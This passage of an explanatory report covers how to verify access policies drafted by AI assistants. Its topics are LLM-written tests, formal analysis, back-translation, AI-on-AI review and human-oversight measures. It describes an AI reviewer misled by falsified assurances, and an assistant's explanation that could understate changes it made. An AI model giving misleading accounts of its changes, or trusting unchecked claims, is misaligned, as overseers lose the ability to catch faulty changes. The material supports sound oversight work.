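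Tests are limited because each one covers a single case that somebody has to think of. A language model can suggest cases cheaply. In experiments reported in *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote access policies for 228 software projects from their code, comments and documentation. A model from a different company used the same material to write test requests with expected answers. Writing and testing a policy took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per project. The researchers reviewed 390 of the tests by hand and found 91.5 to 96.9 per cent correct.

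A failed test doesn't always mean that the policy is wrong. One test of an online bookshop's policy failed because the policy allowed a request that the test marked as forbidden. But a comment in the code recorded an exception for that user, so the policy was right. An administrator who changed the policy to pass the test would have broken a working rule.

A wrong policy can also pass its tests. Mostofa and colleagues warn that a policy and its tests may share errors because both come from the same evidence. If a project file gives the wrong date for replacing the printers, the model that writes the policy and the model that writes the tests will probably both use that date. The risk is greater when one model writes both, as in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline.

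### Formal policy analysis

Formal analysis checks a policy against every possible request instead of testing individual ones. Software turns the policy into a logical formula and looks for any request that breaks a stated limit. The limit can be a "ceiling", which is the most the policy may allow, or a "floor", which is the least it must allow.

For this draft, the ceiling could be that only the break-glass accounts and the two printers may sign in without MFA, and the printers only from the warehouse and before 30 June. The floor could be that the break-glass accounts can always sign in without MFA, and that the printers can too under those conditions. The analysis would find the faults in the group, location, end date and break-glass accounts, and could return an example of each, such as a tablet account signing in from a hotel. It would still miss the supplier's notice period unless somebody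 had written it into the limits.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, used this kind of analysis to measure how often current models get the logic wrong on 375 written requirements. One requirement lets finance managers pay invoices only during business hours, and each invoice also needs approval unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural mistake is to write the network exception as a separate permission, which would let managers on that network pay invoices outside business hours.

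| Model | Valid policies | Policies that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 367 of 375 | 126 of 375 (33.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 375 of 375 | 115 of 375 (30.7%) |

These results are for a single attempt without feedback, and one failed check was enough to fail a policy. The models passed about 70 per cent of the individual checks. Some failures may also come from ambiguous requirements.

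The analysis depends on having the right limits. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to agree on them before a model writes the policy. The system breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. It then calculates the limits from the approved statements and sends the policy back to the model for repair if it breaks them. The final policy allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89 per cent), compared with 132 (66 per cent) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

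A mistake in the approved statements can get past all of these checks. In the paper's example, a musician wants her band to be able to download an album. If the reviewer accepts "band member" as a general role, members of every other band on the site can download it too, and no later check will catch the error. The method also replaces one large approval with many small ones, which could itself cause approval fatigue.

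### Fixed schema rules

A schema defines which fields a configuration file may contain and what kind of value each one takes. Checking a file against it takes almost no effort and catches misspelled fields, missing sections and text where a number belongs. This check would catch none of the five faults, because the draft policy follows the schema.

Schema rules are more useful for repairs. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (September 2026), Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied asked six models to fix 13,495 faults in files for Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers. GPT-5.4 fixed 44 per cent when given only the file, and 91 per cent when the prompt also named and described the fault. With a program that enforced the official schema before and after the model's work, GPT-5.4 fixed 98.6 per cent and DeepSeek R1 fixed 98.5 per cent.

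The number of new faults that GPT-5.4 introduced fell from 392 to 79. The size of that drop is doubtful because the published counts appear to contain a copying error. For five of the six models, the counts of new faults are identical with and without the description, and for GPT-5.4 they differ by one. The count with the schema program is still much lower than any of the others, so the program probably helped.

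A file counted as "fixed" if it matched the schema and no longer set off any of three scanners. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the file does what its owner intended. Their program also fills in missing required fields with default values, which may not be what anyone would have chosen.

### Back-translation

In back-translation, software restates each generated rule in plain language, and a model or a person compares the restatement with the original request. For this draft, one restated rule would be "Accounts in Warehouse devices do not need MFA." The administrator's request covered two printers, so the difference is easy to see.

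In the most detailed test, Habib, Zhang and Haider (November 2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a model turn 714 sentences from requirements documents into access rules. A fixed template restated each rule in English, and the model judged in a separate call whether the source sentence stated that rule. Five simple non-AI checks looked for other signs of problems. The researchers had marked 31 of the 714 sentences as wrongly translated.

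| Sentences | Number | Errors | Minor problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person for review | 75 (10.5%) | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Not sent | 639 | 5 | 109 | 525 |

A reviewer who read only the 75 flagged sentences would see 26 of the 31 errors, and two-thirds of the flags would point to at least a minor problem. Judging all 1,148 rules took about three minutes on a server with two consumer graphics cards. In earlier work, the same group altered 120 rules to cover a broader resource than the sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an ID number. Back-translation found 109 of the alterations, while checks on structure alone found 11.

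The errors that the check missed matter more for this draft. Four of the 31 errors dropped a condition, and the check missed three of those four, probably because a rule without its condition still sounds like part of the original sentence. "Printers do not need MFA" resembles something the administrator did say, so a judge may accept it even though the location and end date are gone. Habib and colleagues conclude that finding such errors requires a check that compares the conditions themselves. The administrator could do this by listing every "only", "until" and "unless" in her request and looking for each in the draft.

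Back-translation can't restate a missing rule either, so the lost exemption for the break-glass accounts leaves no sentence to compare. In the study, 18 of the 31 errors were permissions or duties that the model had failed to record as such, and simple non-AI checks were mainly responsible for finding 17 of them.

### Why a second AI may make the same mistake

Using a judge from another model family helped only a little in that study. That judge found 24 of the 31 errors on its own, the other judge found 26, and the two together found 27.

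A second AI may also rely on the wrong evidence. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested eleven configurations of models from four companies. The models looked for security flaws in program code using notes from an automated scanner. The researchers falsified some of these notes, either by reporting a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or by reporting an existing one as missing (a false alarm).

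False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the missing check and find it, but false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed much the same pattern.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat disputed 28 per cent of them during ordinary audits. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the false ones.

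Telling a model to be sceptical was unreliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the functions where the researchers first tried it, but the gain on new functions was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. A separate step that checked each claim and listed the refuted ones worked better, but it doubles the number of model calls. On functions with a false assurance, this step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent and qwen-plus's from 78 to 84 per cent, though the gain for qwen-plus could also have been due to chance.

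These audits covered C and C++ code, but the same thing could happen with an assistant's explanation of an access policy change. If the draft comes with the note "Existing emergency exemptions are unchanged", a second AI that reads the note may never look at the exemption list. The company could withhold the explanation from the reviewing AI, or have it check each claim against the policy before it gives a verdict.

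### Keeping the reviewer attentive

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep human overseers engaged. They draw on earlier research, but mostly offer these as proposals for AI agents, not as tested results.

One check is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's. The administrator would write down who should be exempt, from where and until when, then compare her notes with the draft. This would expose the wrong group and both missing conditions. She might still forget the break-glass accounts, and she couldn't include a contract term she didn't know about. People who decide first can also change a right answer to a wrong one, as some pathologists did in the experiment with tumour images. The method loses much of the time saving because she does part of the assistant's job herself. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike it.

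Planted wrong suggestions test whether a reviewer is paying attention. In CyberScoop's *Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity’s defining skill*, Dimitrios Bougioukas recommends adding them to controlled workflows and suggests looking more closely when people approve a long queue almost instantly. He runs training at the security company Hack The Box, so he has a commercial interest in testing people's skills, but the advice is sensible. Anthropic's test with planted commands exposed lapses that an approval rate would hardly have shown.

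Planting errors doesn't correct the real ones, and a small number of planted errors gives only a rough measurement. If an administrator catches 9 of 12 in a year, her true rate could be from about 43 to 95 per cent. The planted suggestions must also be harmless if she approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve the measure instead of their decisions.

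A second approver helps only if they check the suggestion themselves. Two people who each independently catch half of all wrong suggestions will together catch 75 per cent, but they catch only 50 per cent if the second relies on the first to have checked. At five minutes each, second reviews of 1,000 suggestions a year would take about 83 hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving an extra review for consequential actions and keeping the overseer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval.

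It also helps if the second approver knows different things from the first. Another identity specialist might miss the supplier's notice period just as the first did. The payroll manager may know nothing about Conditional Access, but she would probably recognise the supplier's name and remember the contract.

Sending fewer, better-explained requests could give people time to check each one. Bougioukas describes an assistant that recommended disabling an account because of unusual activity at 3 a.m. An analyst noticed that the same activity occurred every quarter, when the company closed its books. Disabling the account would have interrupted financial settlement and required days of manual work. Bougioukas doesn't name the company, so readers can't verify the story. Still, a request that included a year of sign-ins would have made the pattern much easier to see.

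A useful approval request for this draft would use the calculated comparison rather than the assistant's description. It might read, "Twelve accounts stop needing MFA. Two emergency accounts start needing it. One account belongs to an outside company." Reducing the number of requests may not be enough on its own, since people who saw fewer prompts in Yan's simulated day approved a larger share of overreaching actions. When related changes are combined into one request, an administrator can also approve a bad change along with nine good ones.

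These checks take time. The agent saved participants in Microsoft's Conditional Access trial about 22 minutes over four tasks, so an extra five and a half minutes of checking per task would have cancelled the saving, though they would still have benefited from its better accuracy. A company can run the automated checks on every suggestion and reserve the slower human ones for changes that could do serious damage.

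Bougioukas proposes judging a change separately by how easily someone can reverse it and by how much it affects. For example, an administrator can disconnect a domain controller, a server that handles sign-ins for a company's network, and reconnect it later, but disconnecting it at the wrong moment can still stop work across the organisation.

### Limiting the damage

Some faults will get through, so a company also needs protections that don't depend on anyone spotting them. The simplest is to bar the assistant from changing the break-glass accounts. An automatic rule could reject any suggestion that changes their exemptions, including this draft, and require people to use a separate procedure. The company should send an alert whenever anyone uses one of these accounts. It should also test the accounts after major policy changes, because they may no longer work.

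An end date limits how long an over-permission lasts only if the software enforces it. In the study by Habib and colleagues, 98 of 715 permissions had conditions that the enforcement software couldn't check, and the ordinary export granted those permissions at all times. The researchers recommend a stricter export that withholds them and leaves another application to check the conditions. If a policy has no field for a date, the administrator may be able to put the printers in a group whose membership expires. She should also set a reminder for early June, because the labels will stop printing if the exemption ends before the replacements arrive.

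Rollback means returning to the previous settings. To do it quickly, an administrator needs a saved copy of the old policy, a way to sign in if the new one locks her out, and some practice. The ten-person startup had no such way to sign in. If 20,000 people at a large company can't work, a ten-minute rollback limits the loss to about 3,300 working hours, while a three-hour search for the right account and setting would lose 60,000.

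Rollback can't undo the exposure of data. When an employee at Meta opened access after following an AI agent's advice, the company could close that access but couldn't reverse the exposure of any data people had already read. Rollback works better for lockouts than for over-permissions, which may have exposed data for months before anyone thinks to reverse them.

In the corrected draft, the administrator exempts the two printers by name, restricts them to the warehouse and sets the end date. She restores the break-glass exemption and leaves the supplier out until the 60 days have passed. She makes the change on a Tuesday morning instead of a Friday evening, while a colleague stays signed in with a break-glass account. They ask the warehouse to print a label and confirm that a tablet account still needs MFA. If either test fails, the colleague restores the old policy.

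### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, particularly when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. Overseers must also be able to interpret, disregard, override or reverse the output. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do all this for each decision.

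These duties probably don't apply to most assistants for administrators. The Act classifies stand-alone systems as high-risk according to their use, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Suggesting MFA for eight accounts isn't one of those uses. The Act also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A tool that did more than security work for a power company might be harder to rule out. So might an AI system that scored administrators on how well they caught planted errors, because the employment category covers monitoring workers' performance.

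The duties don't apply yet to the systems on that list. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Voluntary guidance covers these assistants more directly. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and that developers give the software as few permissions as possible. It warns separately about over-reliance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists automation bias and over-reliance as risks in its 2024 guidance on generative AI.

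NIST's older catalogue of security controls may be more useful in practice. It calls for organisations to analyse the security impact of a configuration change before making it and, on more sensitive systems, to test the change first too. This applies whether a person or an AI suggested the change, and clicking "Approve" doesn't satisfy it.
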